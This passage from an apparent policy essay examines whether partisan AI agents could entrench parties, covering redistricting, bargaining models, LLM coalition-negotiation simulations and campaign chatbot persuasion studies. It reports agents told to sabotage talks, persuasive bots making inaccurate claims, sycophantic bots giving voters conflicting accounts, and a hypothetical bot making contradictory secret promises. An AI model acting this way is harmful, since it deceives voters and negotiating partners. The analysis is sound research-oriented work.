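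Human experts can also run this test, as Rodden did. An agent makes it cheaper to repeat for every draft, but the party still has to decide how much risk to take. An agent told to win as many seats as possible, like the ones in Agentmandering, may recommend the greedy map every time. Texas Republicans might have done better with an agent that advised them to go for two seats and protect their incumbents.

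### How long does the advantage last?

A district map normally stays in force for several elections, so it can entrench the party that drew it. The 2026 results show that voters can overcome even aggressive maps in a landslide. Such maps are harder to overcome in a close election, when a party can lose the national vote by a point or two and still keep the House.

A month before the election, *Some votes are more equal than others* (Schoof, 2026) estimated that Democrats would need 52.4 percent of the vote to win a House majority. Compared with neutral computer-drawn maps, the actual maps gave Democrats 12 extra seats in some states and Republicans 22 in others, a net Republican gain of ten. The legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos told Axios that the bigger risk was 2028, when a narrow Democratic win in the popular vote would almost certainly not be enough to take the House. Trende, from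 the other side, also expects the Republican maps to produce their intended gains once the political climate turns against Democrats, probably in 2028 or 2030.

If these forecasts are right, the Republican maps meet the test for entrenchment despite their poor start. California's map could meet it too. The state's voters approved it, which gives it more legitimacy than a map that a legislature adopts in two days, and it expires after the 2030 election. But a majority in 2025 cannot speak for the Californians who will vote in 2030, some of whom will live in districts designed to make their votes count less.

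A map lasts only as long as the party that drew it can stop others from replacing it. On the morning after the election, Bisognano counted Democratic wins for the governorship and the lower house in Texas, and for full control of state government in six other states. He expected Republicans in Texas and Mississippi to try to redraw their maps again before the newly elected legislators took their seats, which would resemble what the Federalists did with the courts in 1801. An agent's speed would matter in this situation because the outgoing majority has only a few weeks.

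Agents could also weaken the main restraint on greedy maps. A party that must live with its map for ten years needs a margin in case voters change their minds. If it can redraw after every election, it needs a much smaller one. North Carolina used a different map in each of the 2022, 2024 and 2026 elections, and agents would make such frequent redrawing easier. A party could then correct a dummymander after one bad election, if it still controlled the legislature. The districts for the state legislature therefore matter even more than those for Congress, because the party that wins the legislature usually draws both sets.

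## Can partisan agents tilt bargaining in legislatures and coalitions?

A party that needs other parties' votes has to offer them something, and drafting the offer is one of the first jobs a busy party would give an agent. Political scientists have long argued that whoever writes the offer has an advantage well beyond a single vote.

### How much is the draft worth?

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, set out the best-known model of this advantage. A legislature with an odd number of members, n, has to divide a fixed sum by majority vote. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, which the others can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, a proposer is again chosen at random. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the sum by a discount factor, d. If d is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, and if d is 1, delay causes no loss.

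The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides its own. A member who votes no can expect an average share of 1/n in the next round, which is worth d/n today. The proposer therefore offers d/n to just enough members to win, offers nothing to the rest, and keeps this share of the sum:

1 − d(n − 1)/(2n)

With five members and no loss from delay, the proposer keeps 1 − 4/10, or 60 percent. Two members get 20 percent each and the other two get nothing. Although each member has one vote, the proposer needs only two others and can choose which two. If delay reduces the value of a deal, with d at 0.8, those two will accept 16 percent each and the proposer keeps 68 percent. The proposer's share shrinks in larger legislatures, but with 101 members and d at 1 it is still just over half.

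In the model, members have equal prospects until one is chosen at random to make an offer. In coalition talks, however, one party, the formateur, usually leads from start to finish. By the same reasoning, if everyone knew that the formateur would make every offer, it could keep almost everything, because its partners would gain nothing by waiting. Real partners can walk away or force a new election, which limits what the formateur can take.

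Procedure can also limit the proposer's advantage. *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining* finds that the proposer's share falls if members who have had a turn to propose must wait until everyone else has had one. Allowing amendments may help less than people once thought. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach reanalysed the version of the model that allows amendments and found longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

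Parties also differ in size. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) studied a similar model with unequal numbers of votes and found that several small parties can usually replace a large one. A formateur that is 20 votes short can get them from one party with 20 or from two with ten each, and it will look for the deal in which it gives up less.

To exploit this advantage, a party must know the lowest offer each possible partner would accept. An agent could estimate those limits from manifestos, past votes and polls, compare every combination of partners, and redo the comparison whenever someone changes position. Human negotiators do this too, but they can't compare hundreds of clauses overnight.

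### Greedy drafts under two voting rules

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested what models do when they control which offer goes to a vote. Three agents each represented a group and tried to get it as many points as possible, and one of them chose the only offer put to a vote. GPT-4.1 acted for all three groups in 12 games with conflicting interests, each played in two versions. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than no deal would have. When all three had to agree, only two offers passed, and both helped every group.

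Ali then ran 60 games with a newer model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in which every offer needed all three votes to pass. Before the proposer chose a plan, the group with the most to lose could ask for a particular one. The table shows the points at stake in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Group making the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
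| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer sought 77 points for its own group, but the group facing a loss voted no. That blocked the offer, so every group got its payoff from the last row. The proposer's group received 41 points when it could have had 57. Under majority rule, the same votes would have passed the offer and hurt the rival group instead of the proposer's.

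In all 60 games, the group at risk asked for a plan that would have helped everyone. The proposer rarely offered one, and only six games ended in a deal. A public record of the votes would have made the group that wanted a compromise look like it was blocking a deal.

These results suggest that a partisan agent is more dangerous in an ordinary majority vote than in a coalition that needs every partner's agreement. But the proposers were also poor strategists. A better agent would have seen that the greedy offer could not pass and proposed the compromise worth 57 points to its own group, which would still have given the other two groups less than the plan they liked best.

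### Simulating coalition talks

Dividing points is much simpler than writing a programme for government. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to simulate real coalition negotiations. It introduced POLCA, a dataset of manifestos and coalition agreements of governing parties in Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal from 2011 to 2013. Two agents, one for each party, discussed manifesto statements for up to three rounds each. They could support a statement, oppose it, reword it, or give way on something else in exchange. The aim was to predict whether the real agreement would include each statement wholly, partly or not at all.

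The best version, which used GPT-3.5, scored between 36 and 53 out of 100, depending on the party. Moghimifar and colleagues asked the same model to make the predictions without negotiation. The negotiating agents did better for seven of the 12 parties and worse for the other five, even though they received feedback on how closely they matched the real outcome. GPT-4 had also produced the answers treated as correct, and no human checked them. The simulated bargaining therefore added little to what a reader could have guessed from the manifestos.

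*Digital Pantheon*, a more ambitious simulation, recreates the coalition talks after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld governed together afterwards. The researchers trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 model for each party. They first taught each version to present its party's manifesto as its own programme, then to prefer such answers to neutral ones or ones from a rival ideology. During the talks, each agent could also look up relevant passages in its party's manifesto.

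The agents negotiated 22 policy areas, from education to animal welfare, with four rounds for each. A formateur agent collected their positions, wrote a draft and revised it after every round. The researchers ran the whole negotiation three times, and each run produced about 876 provisions.

Another model then traced each provision back through the agents' opening positions to the manifestos and compared it with the agreement the three parties actually signed. The table gives the results.

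| Origin of the provision | Share of all provisions | Share of these absent from the real agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A manifesto promise that survived intact | 43.7% | 47.2% |
| A manifesto promise in weaker form | 13.7% | 53.2% |
| A combination of rival promises | 13.7% | 41.1% |
| An agent's opening position, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 59.2% |
| No source | 22.1% | 75.4% |

More than a fifth of the simulated provisions had not been proposed by any party, including a target of 1.15 percent of national income for education. Overall, 54.2 percent of the provisions were absent from the real agreement, 35.9 percent matched it partly and 9.9 percent matched it fully. The simulation did best on education and worst on the budget, where it tended to invent amounts and deadlines. Sometimes it proposed the opposite of the real agreement, as when it proposed strengthening Unia, an anti-discrimination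 body that the real agreement wound down.

Tracing is useful even if the simulation predicts poorly. A party that let an agent draft a real agreement could use the same method to find every clause that nobody at the table had asked for. These would include any clause planted on purpose, as well as any invented budget figure, which may be an innocent error but could still bind a minister. However, the tracing model can also make mistakes, and human experts have not yet checked a sample of its judgements.

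### Did the largest party win?

*Digital Pantheon* also measures each party's influence. A party gets three points for a promise that survives intact, two points for a weakened promise and one point for a share in a combined promise. The N-VA received 40.0 percent of the points, CD&V 31.8 percent and Open Vld 28.2 percent, and the order was the same in every run.

The N-VA led the talks and had the most influence, as Baron and Ferejohn's model would suggest. But it had less influence than its size alone would justify, since it held half of the coalition's seats. This may be because the three parties had 70 of the 124 seats in parliament and needed 63, so losing even the smallest partner, with 16, would have cost them their majority. In the model, the proposer leaves someone out, but the N-VA could not do that unless it found a replacement. Because the N-VA led the talks in every run, the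 results can't separate the effect of leading them from the effect of being the largest party.

The score also counts every clause equally, whatever is at stake, so a party that sensibly concedes ten minor clauses for one that matters would appear to have lost heavily. Critics can easily use such a count against a party's leaders. After Angela Merkel's conservatives agreed to govern with the Social Democrats in 2018, software attributed 70 percent of the agreement's content to the Social Democrats' manifesto and 30 percent to the conservatives', as Euronews' *German coalition agreement* (2018) reports. Critics were already saying that Merkel had conceded too much.

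### Who trains the broker?

In *Digital Pantheon*, the formateur was supposed to act as a neutral, realistic broker. The paper describes initial tests of two models in this role in a single sentence. An ordinary Gemma model favoured moderate parties, even though the researchers had told it how much voting power each party had. The version trained for the largest party wrote drafts that preserved the leverage implied by that voting power, and the researchers chose it for the main simulation.

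They give no figures for these tests, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the effect holds up, parties could change a coalition agreement by changing the model that writes the compromises, without changing the agents that argue for each side. The ordinary model's preference for moderates resembles the way models playing partisans drift towards their default views. A party with unusual demands would lose some of the influence its voters gave it.

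A broker trained by the largest party raises the opposite worry. The smaller partners can read the instruction to be neutral in its prompt but can't see the partisanship in the model's parameters. This may be realistic in a simulation, since human formateurs also belong to parties. In real talks, the smaller partners should at least know who trained the model.

Coalition partners also can't assume that a standard model will always lean towards the centre. *Digital Pantheon* cites PoliCon, a test based on 2,225 records from the European Parliament, in which models without political training leaned towards the dominant party. Before talks begin, the partners could give several brokers the same positions with the party names swapped and see whose demands each one keeps.

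### Moving votes before the debate

Agents could also influence a legislature from outside. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) used four small open models to simulate legislatures that considered 100 fictional bills. After a committee approved a bill, one interest group represented the industries that would gain from it and another represented those that would lose. Each group could brief up to 12 legislators, and could exaggerate or lie about the bill's effects on their districts.

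With one model, Qwen3-14B, about 90 percent of legislators voted for a bill when only the winning industries had briefed them, against about 30 percent when only the losing ones had. Some or all of this gap may reflect whom the groups chose to brief rather than the influence of the briefings. The groups could see each legislator's party position and how the bill would affect the district, so they may have briefed legislators who already agreed with them.

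Onami and colleagues also ran the simulation without briefings, which is a fairer test. On average across the four models, briefings raised the share of bills enacted by only 2.1 percentage points, but 16 percent of bills had a different outcome without them. Briefings may therefore help some bills and hurt others, with little effect on the total. Removing the budget negotiations with the bureaucracy also changed 16 percent of outcomes, and removing party discipline changed 29 percent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and running the same simulation twice would help show how many.

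Only 1.5 to 5.2 percent of the simulated legislators who had taken a side voted differently after the final debate, depending on the model. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, which simulated American controls on computer chip exports to China. No actor had changed its official position after ten rounds of messages.

The messages still affected what the actors did. Le and colleagues replayed 121 cases in which an actor had accepted another's proposal. Without any proposal, the actor took the suggested action in 5.8 percent of cases. It did so in 35.5 percent with the full persuasive message and in 40.5 percent when the action was merely listed as an available option, so the arguments added nothing measurable. A partisan agent may therefore gain more from getting an option onto the list than from arguing for it well, which is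 another reason to care about who writes the draft.

The prompt can also determine which alliances seem possible. In one run of the chip scenario, the actors formed 77 coalitions, and none included both American and Chinese members. When Le and colleagues told the actors to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. The instruction makes that result almost inevitable, and there was only one run of each version. The lack of any such coalition in the first run is more worrying, because a party leader who used such a simulation to identify realistic partners might conclude that a deal with a traditional enemy was impossible, when the agents had just never considered it.

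### One greedy or hostile negotiator

Coalition talks can fail even if most of the parties want a deal. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six GPT-4 agents negotiate over a large project such as an airport. They had to settle five issues, including funding and location, which allowed 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum it would accept. About 55 deals satisfied at least five of the six parties, including the project's leader and its funder, who both had to consent.

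In most games, all the agents were told to look for a compromise. In others, some agents were told to be greedy, or one was told to sabotage the talks. The table gives the share of games that ended in an acceptable deal.

| Agents in the game | Games with a deal |
|---|---|
| All six willing to compromise | 81% |
| One greedy agent, not the leader | 57% |
| Two greedy agents, not the leader | 65% |
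| A greedy leader | 27% |
| One saboteur, free to choose a target | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

Each version had only 20 games, so the small differences mean little, but the effect of a greedy leader is too large to dismiss. The leader made the final proposal, and its greed did far more damage than any other agent's. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, the proposer takes as much as it can and still gets a deal because it knows exactly what the others will accept. The agents in these games had to guess what the others would accept, and a greedy leader often guessed wrong.

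In some games, the other agents accommodated a greedy agent and agreed to a final deal that favored it at their expense. Abdelnabi and colleagues also told saboteur agents to isolate one party by pushing for deals that it would oppose and others might support. When a saboteur was assigned a target, that party ended up with a lower score. The attack worked best when the saboteur wanted much the same things as the leader and the party paying for the project. Saboteurs without an assigned target were easier to resist because the other agents often kept to what the majority wanted.

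GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors may be better at both attack and defence. Political parties do have incentives to sabotage negotiations. In many countries the outgoing government stays in office until a new one is ready, so its parties can gain from talks that go nowhere, as can a party that expects to do well in a fresh election. Such a party could send an agent with orders to prevent a deal, and its partners might mistake the agent for a tough negotiator with firm principles.

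### Would a neutral go-between help?

Parties could instead share an agent that works for all of them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* tested this idea with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence after they had agreed on a deal. It then proposed a revised deal that would take effect only if both accepted it.

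Of the 75 pairs that got this far, 65 accepted the revision. The revisions almost never changed the price, but they added useful terms the pairs had neglected, such as a closing date or help transferring the domain. People in this group rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people who kept their original deal. Part of the difference may come from the attention they received in the interview, which the comparison group didn't have.

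Disclosure is safer once the main terms are settled. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide her deadline while the price is open, since the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is fixed, she can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Coalition partners could likewise agree on a draft first, then tell a go-between in confidence what they would still like to exchange.

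But a coalition agreement is never final in the way a sale is. The partners fight again over every budget, and knowing what one of them would have given up is still valuable two years later. The go-between would have to keep such secrets for the life of the government, and its operator would hold information that every party wants. Some legal scholars doubt that a company can be loyal to its users when it also owes loyalty to its shareholders. The web-domain study responds that its go-between served two people in one transaction and made no money from their information. A company that sells AI to governments would find it harder to claim that it has no interest in who governs.

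A much simpler aid might bring some of the same benefits. In another version of Ali's 60 games, the proposer saw how many groups would gain from each plan, and the number of games that ended in a deal rose from six to 31. But choosing plans at random would have put a good compromise to the vote about as often. Ali notes that always voting on the plan requested by the group at risk would have done so in every game. Coalition partners could adopt a similar rule without AI by guaranteeing each partner a vote on its own draft of disputed clauses.

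Even a perfectly neutral mediator does not protect parties outside the talks, and it might suggest a clause that makes it harder for them to enter parliament.

### When a bargain changes the rules

A later majority can reverse a bargain over taxes or railways, so the main concern is clauses on elections, appointments and voting procedures.

Suppose that five parties win these shares of the vote in a country with proportional representation:

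| Party | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| A (government) | 41% |
| B (government) | 8% |
| C (opposition) | 39% |
| D (opposition) | 6% |
| E (opposition) | 6% |

The governing parties, A and B, win 49 percent of the vote and lose the election. If they had agreed in their coalition talks four years earlier that a party needs at least 7 percent of the vote to win any seats, D and E would get none, and the government's 49 percent of the vote would become about 56 percent of the seats. The clause could look like a technical measure against fragmentation, since Germany and other democracies have similar thresholds for that purpose. The test is therefore whether this threshold lets A and B stay in office against the wishes of most voters.

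An agent could find such a clause by simulating thousands of elections under slightly different rules, much as it would search for a favourable map. It could then offer B more money for rural buses in exchange for its support. B would also benefit from the threshold, which removes two small competitors.

Some rule changes do not have this effect. The real Flemish agreement of 2019 ended compulsory voting in local elections, which may have helped some parties more than others. But a later majority could still win an election under the new rules and restore compulsory voting by ordinary legislation, so the change does not meet the test for entrenchment.

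Agents may be bad at telling these clauses apart. An agent that had to maximise the influence score in *Digital Pantheon* would trade an electoral threshold for an animal-welfare rule, as long as both came from a manifesto. The experiments described here did not measure how hard a clause would be to reverse. Baron and Ferejohn's model, in which an impatient partner accepts less, suggests that a small party in urgent need of a visible success would be most vulnerable. It may trade its vote on a rule change for little in return, particularly if its agent has instructions to get results before the next party conference.

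A party can reduce this risk by not letting its agent negotiate clauses on elections, courts and voting procedures. Human negotiators would then handle those clauses separately, and nobody could trade them for bus subsidies.

### What parties and legislators do now

Politicians already use AI to write. German speechwriters say it has long helped with leading politicians' speeches (Markwardt, *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Politik*, 2026). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, admitted that newspapers had printed articles by him without disclosing that AI was involved (ntv, *Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Texte von KI schreiben*, 2026). Mario Voigt, who leads the state government of Thuringia, had AI generate a whole speech, which quoted experts who do not exist (IamExpat, *Should AI be used in the German parliament?*). In December 2026, the Social Democrats' new programme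 immediately drew claims that AI had helped write it (HEIST, *ChatSPD*, 2026).

Rhein-Zeitung's *Kanadischer Politiker liest KI-Chatbot-Antwort vor* (2026) describes a Canadian politician who read out a chatbot's reply in parliament. Nobody, including the politician, realised until people online spotted it weeks later. A politician could similarly approve a clause without noticing what it does.

These cases all involve writing, and none involves an agent that bargains for a party. Businesses already use AI to bargain. Walmart's chatbot renegotiates terms with suppliers and closes most of the negotiations it handles, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. Parties may be more cautious, or they may use such agents without disclosing it. Coalition talks are secret, and even governments disclose little about their use of AI. In 2025, when a German opposition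 party asked about this use, the federal government mostly referred to material it had already published, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments*.

For now, the evidence comes from simulations rather than real talks, and some simulations are better tested than others. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies with simulated people, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they seemed plausible. *Digital Pantheon* used a stronger test, comparing its provisions with a real agreement. But that agreement had been public for years before Google released Gemma 3, so some of the matches may come from the model's training data. Its agents also faced no voters, and no party members could reject the deal.

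Models seem to be more reliable at reading agreements than at predicting them. Benoit and colleagues (2025) had language models estimate the political positions in coalition declarations, and the estimates fitted standard theories of government formation better than human coders' estimates did. A party could therefore reasonably use an agent to check a draft for clauses that nobody requested, or to rehearse its own arguments. Letting a simulation decide which partner to approach would be much riskier, because the answer might change if one line of the prompt changed.

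## Can partisan agents in election campaigns create a lasting advantage?

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms openly used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Unlike a coalition partner, who can show a draft agreement to lawyers and refuse to sign it, a voter has no lawyers to review the messages. But she also signs nothing and can vote for someone else in the next election.

### What campaign chatbots did in 2026

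*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), an NPR report, describes companies that train chatbots to sound like candidates and text thousands of voters at once. A person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of these companies, advises campaigns to keep the opening short, with the bot saying a sentence, introducing itself and asking a question. The bot then answers within 30 seconds, in any language. By July, Convos had worked with about 50 campaigns in 2026, compared with ten the year before.

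According to Deseret News (2026), Convos trains its models entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. It probably gives this material to an existing language model, since a website has far too little text to train one from scratch. Relying on this material should limit what a bot makes up. But Nathan Rifkin, whose company organises and raises funds for progressives, told Javaid that bots could still give out false information, and that people could lead them into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

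One of the largest known uses of such agents was in Wisconsin in April, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor for a seat on the state's supreme court, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied. One message offered to answer questions about Taylor's record and introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant". North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the sender is a virtual assistant. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, told Javaid that a disclaimer makes such messages much better but that he still considers them unethical.

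The bots also collect data on what each voter wants from a representative, which campaigns use to shape later messages. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in the business, said that campaigns had never before listened to voters on this scale.

Experts told Javaid that Republicans had adopted AI faster than Democrats, but the users named in these reports are on the Democratic side. They include Taylor's supporters and Ace Parsi, a candidate for Congress in West Virginia. Parsi told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support. He decided to use chatbots anyway because they might help voters feel that someone was listening. These few cases can't show which party used bots more, especially as the companies say their clients avoid publicity.

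### How far can a conversation move someone?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the chats moved people by about nine points. A chat with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o's chats remained.

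The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. When the prompt told a model to use facts and evidence, it moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. But with the information prompt, only 62 percent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

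The false claims themselves did not seem to persuade anyone. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may just be a side effect of making so many claims. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive bot.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points.

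The next table shows how people's stated votes changed. Each figure is the increase in a candidate's support, in percentage points, among people who talked to that candidate's bot compared with people who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Liberal or centre-left candidate | Conservative candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris, 3.1 | Trump, 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
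| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

The American effects may be smaller because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump. Evidence also mattered in these chats, where support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when his bot could cite facts but by only 2.5 when it was told not to. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that the bots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The same model can thus be a less reliable advocate for one side than for the other, as in the debate experiments described earlier.

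Campaigns also need their supporters to turn out. In the American experiment, people who talked to their own candidate's bot became slightly more likely to say they would vote, and talking to the rival's bot did not discourage them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they said. Its studies asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chat with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

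The approaches that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't. Signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, but a party may still gain more by sending its bot to lukewarm supporters, as Defend Our Courts did, than to undecided voters.

### Why a real campaign achieves less

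Researchers pay people to talk to their bots, whereas most people ignore a campaign's text messages. In Wisconsin, fewer than one recipient in a hundred replied. Santalucia puts the usual reply rate at 5 to 10 percent, but the totals Vector Political gives, 2.5 million messages and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, come to about one conversation per hundred messages. (Some of the gap may arise because one person can receive several messages.)

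In the American and Canadian experiments by Lin and colleagues, the bots raised their candidates' support by between 1.4 points, for Trump, and 7.2 points, for Poilievre. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had had a full and equally persuasive conversation, Taylor would have gained roughly 140 to 720 votes. Undecided voters may be easier to move than most, but many of the replies were surely short or rude. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the bot is very unlikely to have decided the election.

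Models also lose much of their persuasive advantage over humans when they communicate by text message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. But the models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A bot that texts a sentence at a time is limited in roughly the same way. It may still be as persuasive as a coached elite debater, though, and a campaign can run thousands of copies.

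Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday use by building an assistant like ChatGPT and recruiting 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

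The open chat changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion changed it by about 1 point, which could be chance. On a broader three-question scale, the effect of quiet persuasion was statistically detectable but about a tenth as large as the open chat's (0.034 standard deviations against 0.36).

Timing explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open chat minutes after it ended, when it was strongest. If that effect had faded to 40 percent of its initial size within a month, as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would still have been about four times the effect of the quiet approach. The main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in the quiet group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic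 news and suggested questions to encourage the topic. People in the quiet group were also more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it.

This experiment applies more to an AI company that secretly favours a cause than to a political party. A party's bot can bring up politics immediately, because that is why it is messaging people. But it has an even harder time getting people to talk, and they know which side it is on.

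### What changes when the other side is a voter

Parties negotiate with each other during campaigns over electoral pacts, debates and ballot access, but no published experiment or reported case appears to involve language-model agents in these talks. In the closest case, reported by the Miami Herald, a Virginia candidate debated an AI version of an absent rival.

Talking to a voter is much less demanding for an agent than talking to a rival party. In coalition talks, every partner sees the same draft and has experts who will look for clauses that contradict what the formateur told them. A voter sees only her own messages, and if the bot misdescribes the opponent's record, the opponent isn't there to correct it. A promise made by text message also isn't binding, so the bot can offer one without giving anything up.

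This gives campaigns a reason to tell each voter something different. Studies have found little benefit from tailoring the argument for a fixed position. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a model personal information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. A campaign's bot could also change the position itself, which may work much better, because a farmer who hears that the candidate will protect his water supply needs little further persuasion.

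Suppose that a district has 10,000 voters and one reservoir, which in a dry year can fully supply either the farms or the town, but not both. A candidate is behind by 4,850 votes to 5,150. Her bot tells 1,500 farmers that she will protect the farms' share, and tells 1,500 people in the town that the town will come first. Each promise persuades 100 of her rival's supporters to vote for her, and she wins by 5,050 votes to 4,950. If she had made either promise in public, she might have gained 100 votes from one group, lost 100 from the other, and still lost the election.

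Suppose a candidate's bot promises water to both farmers and a town, and after she wins, a drought forces her to break one of the promises. If she supplies the town, the farmers can vote against her at the next election. But each farmer knows only what the bot told him, and she can blame the software. A coalition partner whose promise was broken would have a signed agreement and could threaten to bring down the government.

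Such a scheme could easily come to light. If each person who talked to the bot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the messages to a journalist, the journalist has about a 60 percent chance of hearing from at least one farmer and at least one person in the town. The rival could also ask supporters in both groups to question the bot. The risk grows with the number of voters, so a campaign might save its contradictory promises for small groups that rarely meet each other.

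A campaign bot can give voters conflicting accounts of a policy without anyone planning it. If the candidate's website promises only "fair water for everyone", the bot has to fill in the details. Models tend to defer to the person they are talking to, so the bot may well give a farmer one interpretation and a shopkeeper another. Nobody appears to have caught a campaign bot doing this in 2026, but that is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the conversations are private and few people would think to compare them.

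### When does winning an election entrench a party?

Persuading voters does not by itself meet the test for entrenchment. The effect fades, and the other side can hire a bot too.

The fading of persuasion's effects offers less protection than it might seem to, because a change of mind only has to last until election day, while the winner may hold power for years. The risk depends on whether the winner can make a brief advantage last.

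A party might gain a lasting advantage by building up data on voters that its rivals don't have. Using the data only to tailor arguments would add little, but using them to train models could be more valuable. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts which reply will persuade someone. A small open model used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, about the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A party that had talked to millions of voters could try the same method, but a new party would lack the data to do so.

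Campaigns would find this harder than researchers did, because the researchers asked people for their opinions before and after each chat, while a campaign rarely learns whether it changed anyone's mind. The result also suggests that no party can easily keep persuasive bots to itself, because anyone can download a small open model. Exclusive data might give a party an advantage for several elections, but that advantage becomes entrenchment only if the party uses its power to protect it, for instance by passing a law that gives only the governing party access to public voter records.

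Unequal access to platforms raises a similar issue. A company that runs a popular chatbot could steer its users towards one party, or a texting service could refuse to work for the other. Velez and colleagues' findings suggest that secret steering would have a small effect and would annoy some users, but the researchers point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. The disadvantaged party can recover as long as it can use other platforms. If a government pressures companies to turn its opponents away, those opponents may have no other platforms to use, and it will be harder for a later majority to form.

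The most direct way to create a lasting advantage is to win an office that controls the rules, such as the Wisconsin Supreme Court seat. Taylor won a ten-year term, which gave liberals a 5–2 majority on the court. In *Protect the WI Supreme Court*, the campaign group Swing Left urged people to volunteer for Taylor partly because the court faced challenges to the state's congressional map, under which Republicans then held six of eight seats in a closely divided state. The court had earlier struck down gerrymandered maps for the state legislature, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin.

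A judge who serves for ten years may outlast the majority that elected her, so her term needs a justification under the test. A good one is that long terms protect judges from political pressure and both sides could compete for the seat. The court's later decisions on maps matter more. Replacing a biased map with a neutral one makes the party in power easier to remove, while approving a gerrymander drawn by the court's allies helps to entrench them.

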